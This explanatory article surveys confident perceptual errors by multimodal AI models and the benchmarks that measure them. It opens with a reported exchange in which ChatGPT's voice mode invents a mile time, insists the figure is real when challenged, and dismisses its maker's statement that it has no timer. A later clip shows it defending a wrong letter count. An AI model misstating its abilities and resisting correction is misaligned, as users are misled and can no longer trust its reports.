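# Confident perceptual errors by multimodal AI models, and whether correction fixes them

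## How a model turns pictures and video into an answer, and what counts as a perceptual error

Multimodal models are AI models that take images, video or sound as well as text, and answer in text or speech. Vision-language models are multimodal models that answer text questions about images or video. People use them to read charts, describe photographs, search recordings and talk to an assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. They also make elementary mistakes. A model may miscount the objects in a picture, say a cup is to the left of a plate when it is to the right, or misstate how long an event lasted, and it often words a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. Researchers therefore study how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and whether an objection from the user, a second look or more training corrects the errors.

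### The timer exchange

In spring 2026 a short video made one such failure widely known. A TikTok user called Husk told ChatGPT's voice mode that he was going out to run a mile and asked it to time him. About five seconds later, according to Business Report's *ChatGPT’s Timer Limitation* (2026), he said he was back, and ChatGPT gave his time as 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Husk pointed out that the run had lasted only seconds. ChatGPT's replies, transcribed in Landymore's *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He’s Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue*, were promises that this was the real time. Husk then told ChatGPT that it could admit it if it wasn't able to time him, and it answered that it was doing its best. When he asked again whether it had got ten minutes, it replied "Yup!"

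Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, watched the clip during an interview on the podcast Mostly Human. He called the fault a known issue, explained that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer, and guessed that it would take "maybe another year" before something like that worked well. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It'll Take Another Year Before ChatGPT Can Start* describes what happened when Husk played this statement back to ChatGPT. It replied that Altman was talking about some other voice models, repeated that it could keep time, and timed another near-instant mile at 7 minutes and 42 seconds. The failure did not depend on Husk's delivery. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence* describes a test with a ten-minute timer for baking cookies and concludes that ChatGPT still could not keep time.

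The clip is poor evidence about the best models of that spring. Willison (2026) pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many users assumed. Asked for its knowledge cutoff, it answered April 2024, which puts it in the era of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released that year. (A model's account of itself is shaky evidence, as Husk's clip shows rather well, but the date fits how the voice mode performed.)

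OpenAI has since replaced that model with GPT-Live, a new family of voice models launched on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) credits the new design with "a better sense of time", but it doesn't mention a timer, and the tests it reports cover conversation quality, science questions, web search and telephone support, not timekeeping. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record an August 21 update that improved the model's sense of the user's local time, which helps it tell morning from evening but not how long a run took. Between mid-August and the end of October, the notes also record plugins for voice conversations and an upgrade to GPT-Live-1.1, but no timer. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* lists web search, memory, visual widgets and connected apps among the new mode's abilities, but no timer, though a plugin could in principle supply one. The two older voice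 modes, including the design that failed Husk, retire on December 11, 2026, but OpenAI has not announced in any of these documents that GPT-Live can time a run.

Husk's exchange combines a wrong judgment, confident wording, and resistance to correction. ChatGPT judged a five-second interval to be ten minutes. The promises made the answer sound confident, and so did giving the time to the second, which implies that somebody measured it. ChatGPT then kept its answer after a direct objection, and later even though the head of the company that built it had contradicted it.

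A model's accuracy, its confidence and its response to correction can easily vary independently. A model can miscount the people in a photograph and add that it isn't sure. It can state the right number firmly, then drop it as soon as the user disagrees. It can also state a wrong number firmly but correct it at the first objection, which is much less troublesome than the fault Husk met. The distinction matters for repairs because if OpenAI had only trained ChatGPT to give way when a user objects, that would have spared Husk the argument without making the model any better at timing a mile.

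### From picture to words

The leading AI companies publish few details of their systems, but LLaVA-1.5 has a simple version of the common design. Academic and Microsoft researchers released this open vision-language model in 2023.

The software first resizes the picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 square patches, 24 across and 24 down, each 14 pixels on a side. The patches go into the vision encoder, a neural network already trained to match images with their captions. The encoder turns each patch into a list of 1,024 numbers. It processes the patches together, so the list for a patch showing a dog's ear can also carry information about the rest of the dog.

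The language model cannot use these lists directly, because it represents each word or piece of a word as a list of a different length. A small network called a projection converts them. In the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, the projection turns each patch's list into 4,096 numbers, the same length as the list for a word. The language model then processes one sequence of 576 items from the picture and a few dozen from the user's question.

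The language model produces its answer one token (a word, part of a word or digit) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. If a user asks how many dogs are in a picture and the answer is "three", the system picked "three" because it had a high probability given the picture and the question. The system has no dedicated component for counting, measuring lengths or timing events, so it produces a count by the same process as any other text.

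The model's probabilities depend on both the picture and the model's prior, which is what its training leads it to expect before it sees the picture. The prior usually helps, since a blurred shape on a lead in a park is probably a dog. It misleads when the picture is unusual, such as a photograph edited to give a dog a fifth leg.

Many newer models accept larger pictures and produce more items from each, and some have no separate encoder. It is still roughly accurate to say that a model divides a picture into patches, turns the patches into lists of numbers, and places those lists in a sequence that the language model continues.

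A ten-minute video at 30 frames per second has 18,000 frames. At LLaVA-1.5's rate of 576 items per picture, the language model would have to take in more than ten million items before it reached the question. Most systems therefore use frame sampling, which means they feed the model a selection of frames and discard the rest. Google's developer documentation for its Gemini models gave one frame per second as the default in 2025, and let developers choose another rate. At that default, the model would receive 600 frames of the ten-minute video, or one in thirty. According to the same documentation, fast action may lose detail. A hand movement that takes half a second can fall between two sampled frames, so the model receives only the frames before and after it. Sampling also affects estimates of how long something lasted, because the model has to work out duration from the sampled frames and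 any time labels that come with them.

Models process sound differently from pictures and video, and how they process it directly affects the timer example. OpenAI describes the original ChatGPT Voice as a chain of three models, in which one transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and another model read the reply aloud. If a user says he is starting a run and later says he is back, the transcript doesn't show how long he was gone unless the software adds the times. The later Advanced Voice Mode processed audio within a single model but still worked in turns, responding only after the user had stopped speaking. GPT-Live takes in sound continuously, even while it is speaking. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, it decides many times a second whether to talk, listen, wait, break in or call a tool. OpenAI's claim that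 GPT-Live has a better sense of time is based on this change.

### What counts as a perceptual error

A perceptual judgment is an answer that can be settled by looking at the input, such as a count, a position or a duration. It is a perceptual error if the input shows it to be wrong, wherever in the system the fault arose. If a table has four legs and the model answers "three", the error is perceptual whether the encoder blurred two legs together or captured all four and the language model still wrote the wrong number.

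Other mistakes look much like perceptual errors to the user. If a photograph shows four cups on a kitchen table and a model reports three, it has made a perceptual error. If it correctly reports four, but answers "three" when the user says that six guests are coming and asks how many cups are missing, it has made a reasoning error. If it describes a teapot that isn't in the photograph, it has invented an object, which researchers usually call object hallucination. If it says the tea was poured eight minutes ago, it has made a claim about something it could not sense, because a single photograph does not record when the tea was poured.

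These categories overlap somewhat. An invented object, like a miscount, can be checked by looking at the photograph, and a model that reports five cups where there are four has in a sense invented one. The separation is still useful because testing whether an object is present is different from testing how many there are or where they are. Reasoning errors need their own check. A wrong final number could come from misreading the picture or from mishandling the sum, so a tester has to ask for the count separately.

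Frame sampling makes some errors harder to classify. Suppose a user uploads a video in which a man waves once, between two sampled frames. Anyone who watches the video can see that he waved, but the model never received a frame that shows it. Because the user supplied the whole video, it seems fairest to call a wrong answer a perceptual error of the system, even though the model could not have found the wave by examining its frames more carefully.

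Some counting failures are not perceptual errors as defined here. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes another viral clip, from September, in which ChatGPT miscounted the E's in a word and then defended its answer when the user confronted it. This error is about spelling, since a language model processes a written word as one or a few tokens rather than as separate letters, and a spoken word has no letters to count. The clip still suggests that resistance to correction continued after the spring and is not limited to questions about time.

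The timer exchange is the same kind of case as the tea. Altman said the voice model had no tool for starting a timer, and a model that works in turns has little else with which to measure the time between two remarks. ChatGPT could not have found the right figure by attending more closely to its input. It should have said that it could not time the run. Instead it gave 10:12 and 7:42, both believable times for an amateur running a mile, as one would expect if the numbers came from the model's prior about such runs.

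A runner who asks for his time normally gets one, so a model that continues the conversation in the likeliest way will give a time unless its training has made it more likely to admit that it can't measure one. ChatGPT's claim that keeping time was a basic part of what it could do may have the same origin, since most voice assistants can set a timer. Business Report's article concluded that ChatGPT was programmed to lie about its abilities, but neither reply requires such programming. This explanation is an inference from how such models work, as OpenAI has not published an analysis of the case.

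The classification is less certain for GPT-Live. Because it takes in sound continuously, it might be able to tell how much time has passed, much as a person can tell five seconds of silence from ten minutes. If GPT-Live reported five seconds as ten minutes, that could be a perceptual error. Whether it is depends on how much timing information remains in the numbers the model works with, and OpenAI has not said.

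Inventing ten minutes on a mile run does no harm, but AI tools also increasingly help to analyse police body camera footage, where errors are more serious. *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (Princeton Engineering, 2026) reported in September that models tested by Princeton researchers could not identify basic details in one case out of four, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun. These are perceptual judgments in the strict sense, since a person can usually settle them by watching the recording. Besides how often the models failed, a reviewer would need to know whether they said they could not tell or confidently gave a wrong answer. A reviewer who is told that the model cannot tell whether an officer drew a gun will go back to the recording, but one who is told flatly that no gun appeared has no reason to check.

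## Errors in counting

Counting the cups on a table requires finding each cup, telling the cups apart, and keeping a total. Each step can fail on its own. A small cup behind a jug may be missed, which makes the count too low. Two cups that touch may be counted as one, and in a video, a cup that leaves the picture and comes back may be counted twice. The total can be wrong even when the first two steps succeed, as when a model describes five cups one after another and then answers "four".

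A model can also produce a number without counting. If it recognises a dog, it can answer "four legs" from its prior expectation about dogs. That answer is right for almost every photograph of a dog, so ordinary photographs can't show whether the model counted. Researchers therefore test models with counterfactual images, which are altered so that the true answer differs from the expected one.

### Familiar things with an unfamiliar number of parts

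In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, published at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) introduced a test of this kind called VLMBias, with 1,392 images in seven domains. For the animals, they listed 100 well-known species and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate a realistic side view of each and then add a leg. They checked the images by eye and kept 91 animals whose extra leg was clearly visible: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They made the logos in much the same way and put them on cars and sports shoes. For the other five domains, they drew the images with code, which gave them exact control over the change.

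Most of these domains depend on knowledge from outside the picture, such as the number of stripes on the American flag. In the patterned grids, which the researchers invented, the expected answer comes from the neighbouring cells, because the number of dots or tally marks follows a regular pattern in every cell but one.

Vo and colleagues asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", of five models from 2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. As a check, they first showed the models 66 unaltered images, and all five scored 100%. On VLMBias, the average accuracy was 17.05%. The table gives the averages for each domain.

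| Domain | Change to the image | Correct answers | Wrong answers that match the expected one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | A different number of stripes, points, circles or curves | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) pieces | One piece missing or swapped | 26.3% | 67.9% |
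| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | Half unchanged, half with the true answer reversed | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |

If anything, the headline figure overstates the models' accuracy, because it includes the illusions, which are yes-or-no questions on which guessing gives 50%. Without them, the average falls to about 11%. Among the animals, the models did worst on the three-legged birds, with an average accuracy of 1.01%. Four of the five models never got one right, and GPT-4.1 was right 5% of the time. The pictures are clear enough for people to count the legs. In a test with 78 volunteers, those who saw each animal for two seconds counted correctly on 94% of the altered pictures, and those who saw it for a fifth of a second did so on 50%.

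The last column of the table shows what Vo and colleagues call the bias rate, the share of all answers that match the expected but wrong one. It is meant to distinguish answers based on expectation from simple miscounts. A model that miscounted five legs would sometimes say six, but 75.70% of all answers were the expected number and only 7.25% were some other wrong number. The measure is imperfect because most of the altered counts are one away from the expected count. A model that looks carefully but misses one of five legs gives the same answer as a model that assumes there are four. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so every error on them counts toward the bias rate.

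A further experiment gives better evidence that recognition causes the errors. Vo and colleagues removed the background from each image, for instance by cropping an animal down to its legs, and asked the same questions. Accuracy rose by 21 points, to 38.14%. The larger size of the legs in the cropped images is unlikely to explain much of the gain, since tripling the resolution of the original images added less than three points. The models seem to have done better mainly because they had less to recognise.

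The same experiment also showed some ordinary miscounting. Without the familiar puma to prompt the answer "four", the models often gave another wrong number. The bias rate fell by about 41 points, roughly twice as much as accuracy rose, so about half of the answers that no longer followed expectation were still wrong.

Even showing the models the original animal and the altered one side by side didn't help much. When Vo and colleagues asked the five models whether the two animals had the same number of legs, they correctly said no only 12% of the time, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. But in one small open model that the researchers examined, the vision encoder had captured the extra leg.

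Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. On VLMBias, their accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell as it got longer still. Vo and colleagues interpret the fall as overthinking. But the models control how long they reason, and they may reason longest about the images that are hardest for them, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the errors. o3 did no reasoning on more than a third of the questions.

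In ChatGPT, o4-mini could run code to crop and enlarge an image, but it did so for only about 30% of the questions. Its overall accuracy was 25% with tools available and 23% without them. When it used the tools, it was right about half the time, though it may have chosen the questions where they were most useful.

Models that have to find the legs one by one did best on the altered animals. Moondream-2B, which is far smaller than the commercial models, has a counting mode that returns the position of each item, and the researchers took the number of positions as its answer. It scored 74% on the animals but got none of the patterned grids right.

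The models gave little warning that they were wrong, which may be the worst finding for users. Vo and colleagues ran the whole test five times with o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two models were right about 18% of the time on average, yet they gave the same answer in about 93% of the repeats. When asked how confident they were, they answered 91% on average.

### What newer models have improved

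Vo and colleagues also ran two later models from 2025 on the same images. xAI's Grok 4 scored 17.71%, no better than the earlier models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30.72%, ten points above the best of the original five. More than half of that gain came from the chess pieces, on which GPT-5 scored 85% and o4-mini 44%. On the animals, GPT-5 was still right less than 5% of the time.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which came out in June 2026. It used 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary version and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Most of the counts were small, because models can usually count two or three items, so an error there is more likely to come from expecting the usual number. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures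 and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

VLMBias and CounterCount use different pictures, and many of the changes in CounterCount are larger than a single extra leg, so the difference between 17% and almost 50% should not be read as a year's progress. CounterCount also offered four possible answers, so guessing would give 25%, although the average was nearly as high (46.8%) when the models had to supply the number themselves. The clearest improvement is still GPT-5's on the original VLMBias images. CounterCount does show that the fault persisted in 2026, since 77% of the models' errors on altered pictures were the expected number.

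High scores on ordinary pictures were a poor predictor of scores on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the ordinary versions, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the altered versions, with 64.6% and 62.1%.

The models gave the expected number more often when a part was missing (about 65% of the time) than when the picture had extra parts (22% to 36%). Errors on missing parts are more worrying for practical use, since real objects lose parts far more often than they gain them.

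Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off for their main comparison, so the models might do better with stronger settings. But turning reasoning on added only 3.8 points on average in the four models they tested that way. Telling the models in advance that some counts might be unrealistic added 4.3 points, and so did blurring everything except the parts to be counted. Blurring helped much less than removing the background in VLMBias, perhaps because the models can still recognize the animal from an unblurred leg or feather.

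Naming the animal in the question seems to make little difference. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words like "parrot" with "animal" and found almost no change. When Vo and colleagues added names to neutral questions for o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy fell by 4.75 points, but the loss was mostly on chess pieces and flags, and the names made no difference on animals. A picture of a parrot is apparently enough to make a model answer "two legs", even if the question doesn't say "parrot".

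### Shapes with no expected number

Tests with plain shapes on a white page show how well models count when they can't rely on a familiar answer. In *Counting to Four is still a Chore for VLMs*, Le, Irawan and Vo (2026) gave ten small open models released between 2023 and 2025 a test called CountingTricks. The images showed between 3 and 12 circles, squares or triangles, varying in size, spacing and position relative to the model's image patches. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was right 50.52% of the time, and the oldest, LLaVA-1.5, 11.82%.

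Some of the results point to particular steps of counting. Small shapes are harder to find, and average accuracy rose from 39% to 53% when the researchers replaced small circles with larger ones. Shapes that touch or nearly touch are harder to tell apart, and accuracy dropped sharply in crowded layouts, with one model scoring 8.9% in one such layout. Accuracy also fell steadily as the number of shapes grew, with an average correlation of about −0.78, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decline. This decline is harder to attribute to one step, because a model has to find each additional shape, tell it apart from the others and add it to the count.

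Difficulty alone doesn't explain all the errors. LLaVA-1.5 never gave a right answer when there were 7, 8, 9 or 11 shapes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B never got 11 right either, but it got 12 right 20.1% of the time, although twelve shapes should be at least as hard to count as eleven. Le and colleagues infer that when the models can't determine the count from the picture, they give numbers that are common in their training text. If so, some of the correct answers of 12 were luck, because a model that answers "12" for any largish group will be right whenever the group has twelve shapes.

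With larger groups, a model's count can be roughly right but almost never exact. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on pictures with up to 50 shapes. It measured relative error, the size of the mistake divided by the true number, so answering 36 for 40 shapes gives 0.1. The error was mostly under 0.1 below ten shapes and grew with the number of shapes, fastest beyond 30. With the plainest wording of the question, the models gave the exact number for 9% to 27% of the pictures, depending on the model and the kind of picture.

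Stripes or checks, whether on the shapes or behind them, raised the error for most models, probably because they make it harder to tell where one object ends. On patterned backgrounds, describing the objects in more detail in the question reduced the error for most models. But when the objects themselves were patterned, specifying pattern, colour and shape together lowered accuracy in all four models, by as much as 11 points. Sengupta and colleagues suggest that the models then have to match several features to each object while they count, which makes miscounting more likely.

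These are small or medium-sized open models, so their scores are weak evidence about the best commercial systems. Models have clearly improved on simple shapes. Vo and colleagues cite BlindTest, an older test of basic vision. Its creators reported 58% accuracy in 2024, and OpenAI reported about 90% for o3 and o4-mini in 2025, when the models could crop and enlarge the image.

### Counting over time

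The items to be counted in a video may never appear together. As a camera moves around a room, the number of chairs in view differs from the number shown so far, and to get the second number right a model has to remember which chairs it has already counted. *VCBench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses counting to test whether a model keeps track of a scene while a video plays.

The models tested so far have great difficulty counting in long videos. *Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting* (Tsuchiya, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) introduces EC-Bench, a test that uses 152 videos of more than half an hour each and asks questions such as how many yellow cards appeared in an entire football match. The best of 22 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the exact number 23.74% of the time, while people did so 82.97% of the time. All the models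 date from 2025 or earlier. The human score suggests that some of the questions are difficult or ambiguous even for people.

Frame sampling accounts for part of the gap. The commercial models received 128 frames from each video, along with a transcript of the speech. At the median video length of 47 minutes, that is one frame every 22 seconds. The average question depends on three or four separate stretches of video, and half of these stretches last about 17 seconds or less, so some must have fallen between frames. Tsuchiya and colleagues chose this limit to compare the models on similar terms, and a system that takes in the whole video might do better. But when they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash more frames, its scores rose only up to a point and then fell.

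EC-Bench also has questions that ask for a list instead of a number, which shows whether a model found the right items. Tsuchiya and colleagues scored the lists with F1, which combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of true items that were listed. GPT-5 had the best model score, 29.98%, against 78.57% for people. Models that were better at listing were usually better at counting too, which suggests that many wrong totals came from failing to find the right items. Requiring four models to list the items before giving a number improved all four, but by three points at most.

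*The Low-Frequency Trap* (Baskar, Cai and colleagues, August 2026) tested how Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash counts events in 2,190 generated clips of 24 seconds each. The clips were generated because it is hard to tell which step went wrong in a natural video, where nobody controls how many events happen or how quickly. In each clip, a ball hits the walls, an object blinks, or a diagram switches from one state to another and stays there until the next switch. Each clip has between 0 and 12 events, at rates from one every two seconds to four a second, and the program that drew the clips recorded the time of every event. The researchers asked Gemini to list the events with their times and give a total, then compared its list with the record.

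Gemini's total was right for 37.1% of the clips with state changes, 19.6% of those with the ball and 6.4% of those with blinks. It received about one frame a second, so a blink could fall entirely between two frames, while a new state would still be visible in the next frame. When state changes came no faster than once a second, Gemini counted reliably (at least eight right answers out of ten) up to twelve, the highest number in the test. It never reached that standard with blinks, even when there was only one.

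The errors in Gemini's lists varied with the number of events and how quickly they came. When there were at most three events and they came slowly, Gemini reported about 19% more events than had happened. In 15.3% of these clips it gave the right total even though its list matched the record poorly, presumably because invented events made up for missed ones. When there were five or more events in quick succession, most of the events it listed were real, but it listed only 28% as many as had occurred, and its total was right for 0.2% of the clips.

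Baskar and colleagues then gave Gemini more frames from the ball clips. At four frames a second, its accuracy on the totals rose from 19.6% to 29.3%, but the F1 score of its lists of hits fell from 36.6% to 3.7%. The F1 score depends on the times the model reports, so some hits marked wrong may have been real hits listed at the wrong time. The researchers next supplied three frames from around each hit, so the model no longer had to search for them, and accuracy rose to 68.6%. It was nearly perfect for up to five hits, dropped to about two thirds at six, and was close to zero at ten or more. Since the model had a picture of every hit, most of the remaining errors must have come from failing to keep the hits separate or to keep track of the total.

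The pattern seen with animated balls also appears in real video. In 151 clips of people repeating an exercise, Gemini's correct answers were concentrated among those with fewer than four repetitions.

Two models can also get the same score while making different errors. On the clips with blinks and state changes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which received one frame a second as still images, gave the right total about 22% of the time, almost exactly Gemini's average for those two tasks. But its lists contained 62% of the true events, about twice Gemini's share. In 30% of the clips, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a mostly accurate list and then a wrong total, which rarely happened with Gemini. Some of these are clearly errors in adding up the list, since a model can list every event correctly and still give the wrong total. In others, the model may have added correctly but missed an event. The researchers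 treated a list as accurate if its F1 score was at least 80%, so a list with eleven of twelve events would pass, even if the model's total of eleven was wrong only because of the missing event.

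## Errors about position, distance and direction

A model may find and count every object on a table but still be wrong about where they are. Researchers test this with three kinds of question. Relation questions are about how objects are arranged in the picture, such as whether a mustard bottle is to the left or right of a Rubik's cube. Measurement questions are about quantities, such as the distance in metres between a keyboard and a TV. Viewpoint questions are about how a scene would look from another position, such as which of two objects pictured from the front would appear on the left when seen from the side. The measurement example comes from VSI-Bench, a video test that Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Thinking in Space*. The other two come from *SpinBench* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026), which uses still pictures.

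Relation questions clearly test perception, but distance and viewpoint questions are less clear-cut. A photograph doesn't record scale, so a realistic doll's house and a real room can look the same, and an estimate in metres depends partly on knowing how big the objects shown usually are. A viewpoint question requires the model to interpret the picture and then work out how the scene would look from elsewhere, so a wrong answer may come from either step.

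### Distances in metres

VSI-Bench has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos, in which a camera moves through a home, office, laboratory or factory. The videos come from existing collections of 3D scans, so the true sizes and distances are known. The eight tasks are counting objects, judging which object is nearest, giving an object's direction, planning a route, recalling the order in which things appeared, and estimating distances, object sizes and room sizes.

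Yang and colleagues score numerical answers by mean relative accuracy, because requiring an exact match would be too strict for distances. They divide the size of the mistake by the true value to get the relative error, then compare it with ten limits, from 50% down to 5% in steps of five percentage points. The score is the share of limits that the error is below. Suppose the keyboard is 2.5 metres from the TV and a model answers 2.9. The relative error is 0.4 divided by 2.5, or 16%, which is below the seven limits from 50% to 20%, so the answer scores 0.7. An answer of 2.6 metres would score 1, and an answer of 4 would score 0.

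Human testers averaged 79.2 overall on a sample of 400 questions, but only about 47 on absolute distance. If all their estimates had been off by the same proportion, a score of 47 would mean an error of roughly 30%, or 75 centimetres on a distance of 2.5 metres. They scored between 94 and 100 on counting, relative distance, direction, route planning and order of appearance.

This makes it harder to say what counts as an error. A count of four cups is wrong if there are five, but if any departure from the true distance were an error, people would be wrong about nearly every distance they estimate. It seems more sensible to call an estimate an error when it falls outside the range careful people would give. By that standard, 2.9 metres is acceptable for the keyboard and the TV, but 6 metres is not.

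The wording of an estimate can also mislead users. "About three metres" makes clear that the number is approximate, while "2.93 metres" implies that someone measured the distance, just as ChatGPT's 10 minutes and 12 seconds implied that it had timed the event. Mean relative accuracy doesn't account for wording, so a model can do well on VSI-Bench and still give users a false impression of precision.

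The best of the 15 models in the original test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, trailed people by 33 points overall but came close to them on absolute distance and room size. A model can come close to human scores on these tasks without seeing nearly as well as people do. In *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-5 estimates dimensions by identifying objects and reasoning from their usual sizes, much as people use a drinks can to judge the size of the things around it. The method works well in ordinary rooms, but it relies on the same kind of prior that leads models to count four legs on every dog, and it would presumably fail in a room with unusually large or small furniture.

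### The view from somewhere else

SpinBench has 2,739 questions about objects on tables, household goods, cars and faces. Zhang and colleagues tested 43 models, the newest from 2025. GPT-5 had the highest overall accuracy at 78.5%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 75.2%, while people averaged 91.2%. Accuracy varied greatly between tasks. The table uses a score adjusted for guessing, on which 1 is perfect, 0 is equal to guessing, and a negative number is worse than guessing.

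| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, as the picture shows it | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Which object is closer, seen from behind | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Which object is on the left or right, seen from the side | 0.38 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.89 |
| Which way a person turned, from the viewer's position | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Which way a person turned, from that person's own position | 0.55 | −0.66 | −0.15 | 0.61 |

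GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handle simple relations about as well as people do, and they also handle the view from behind, which only requires swapping near and far. The view from the side is harder because near and far become left and right. If a meat can stands in front of a pudding box, somebody looking from the left side of the scene sees the pudding box on the left and the can on the right. People find this only slightly harder than the view from behind, but both models' scores fall sharply.

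The questions about turning reveal a bias toward the viewer's position. The model is given two photographs of a person, taken before and after a turn, and has to identify which way the person turned. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 97% of the time when the question asked for the direction as the viewer sees it, but only about 17% of the time when it asked for the direction from the person's own position. Guessing would be right about half the time, so Gemini evidently detected the turn but described it from the viewer's side regardless of the question. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause is training data dominated by descriptions from the viewer's position. GPT-5's accuracy differed much less between the two types of question, and people had trouble with both, especially when answering from the viewer's position.

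Yang and colleagues had found a similar mistake on VSI-Bench. In one video, the camera pans right from the edge of a bed to a wall with a window. Asked about a route from the door to the bed and then to that wall, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that the turn at the bed was to the right, matching the camera's movement, but a person walking the route would have to turn left. The researchers asked the model to explain 163 of its wrong answers and sorted the explanations by hand. They attributed about 71% of the errors to spatial reasoning and the rest to misrecognised objects or to faults of language and logic. This percentage is only a rough guide, because a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

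SpinBench offers a more direct check, because some of its questions state the arrangement in words, so the model doesn't have to read it from the picture. With the arrangement stated, GPT-4o's score on the view from behind rose from 0.35 to 1.00, which suggests that its errors came from reading the picture. GPT-5's score on the view from the side rose only from 0.38 to 0.53, so most of its errors seem to come from working out the new view. Zhang and colleagues compared 39 models on the questions with a stated arrangement, and 16 did worse than chance.

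Models also have trouble with rotation. GPT-5 scored 0.12 on judging whether a household object had turned clockwise or anticlockwise between two pictures, while people scored 0.93. *Rotated, but How Far?* (October 2026) has since introduced a benchmark dedicated to rotation, which it tests in coarser and finer steps.

*MMSI-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) requires models to combine information from several pictures. A question may ask where one room is relative to another when no single picture shows both. Six researchers spent more than 300 hours choosing photographs and writing 1,000 questions with four possible answers each, and reviewers removed any question that could be answered from one picture or from common sense. GPT-5 scored 41.9%, compared with about 97% for people and 25% for guessing. GPT-4o scored close to chance without the pictures, so general knowledge about rooms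 and streets is little help.

GPT-5 scored highest on measurement tasks, at 60.9%, and lowest on judging the relative position of two regions and how the camera had moved, at about 32% each. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. InternVL3-78B, an open model, beat a version with about 1/78 as many parameters by only 1.5 points, so the researchers suspect that the models lack suitable training data.

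### Steady answers that are wrong

The distance between two parked cars stays the same when the photographer walks around them, so a model that measures distances well should give the same answer from every position. *Consistent Yet Wrong* (Bhat and Yamasaki, 2026) tested whether the reverse is true, and a steady answer shows that the model has measured the distance. Its benchmark, ViewDiag, has 1,308 questions about 176 pairs of objects, with each pair shown from two to ten positions. The scenes include streets and both real and computer-generated interiors.

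Several models gave steady answers that were far off. Qwen2-VL-7B was off by 6.42 metres on average and LLaVA-1.6 by 7.79 metres. ZoeDepth, a program built only to estimate depth, was off by 4.59 metres. Most of the large errors came from the street scenes, where Qwen2-VL-7B was off by 16.57 metres on average, compared with about one metre in real interiors.

The strongest evidence that these models were not measuring distance is that they often gave the same answer for different pairs of objects. LLaVA-1.6's most common answer made up 56% of its answers, Qwen2-VL-7B's made up 40%, and ZoeDepth's made up only 1%. Rounding may explain some of this difference, because a program that calculates to several decimal places rarely produces the same number twice. But it can't explain why more than half of LLaVA-1.6's answers were identical when the true distances ranged from a gap between pieces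 of furniture to a stretch of road. Bhat and Yamasaki suggest that the models learned a few typical distances in training and use them when the picture is hard to judge.

They also compared the internal activity of three models across pairs of views that had produced the same answer. In SpatialRGPT, a specialised spatial model, the activity was nearly identical for both views. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the activity changed even though the answer stayed the same. A model that measured correctly would also show this second pattern, because it would process a different picture and arrive at the same distance, so the pattern points to a problem only when the answer is wrong. It also appeared in DepthLM, which was more accurate than any of the general vision-language models.

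ViewDiag covers one task, and the general models it tests are small, open and mostly a few years old, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. The argument about consistency doesn't depend on those numbers. A model that answered "two metres" to every question would be perfectly consistent without using the picture. We can tell that a model uses the picture only if its answer stays the same when only the camera moves and changes when the distance changes.

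Consistency across different wordings is a better test, though it has a similar weakness. SpinBench asks which object is on the left and then which is on the right, and it counts the two answers as consistent if both are correct or both are wrong. A model that names the same object each time fails this check, but a model that always confuses front and behind would get a perfect score. Among the 43 models, consistency and accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.89, and the least consistent models were among the least accurate. The connection was looser among the top models, where InternVL3-38B was more consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro but less accurate. When two related answers disagree, at least one must be wrong, but as *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) notes, the disagreement doesn't reveal which.

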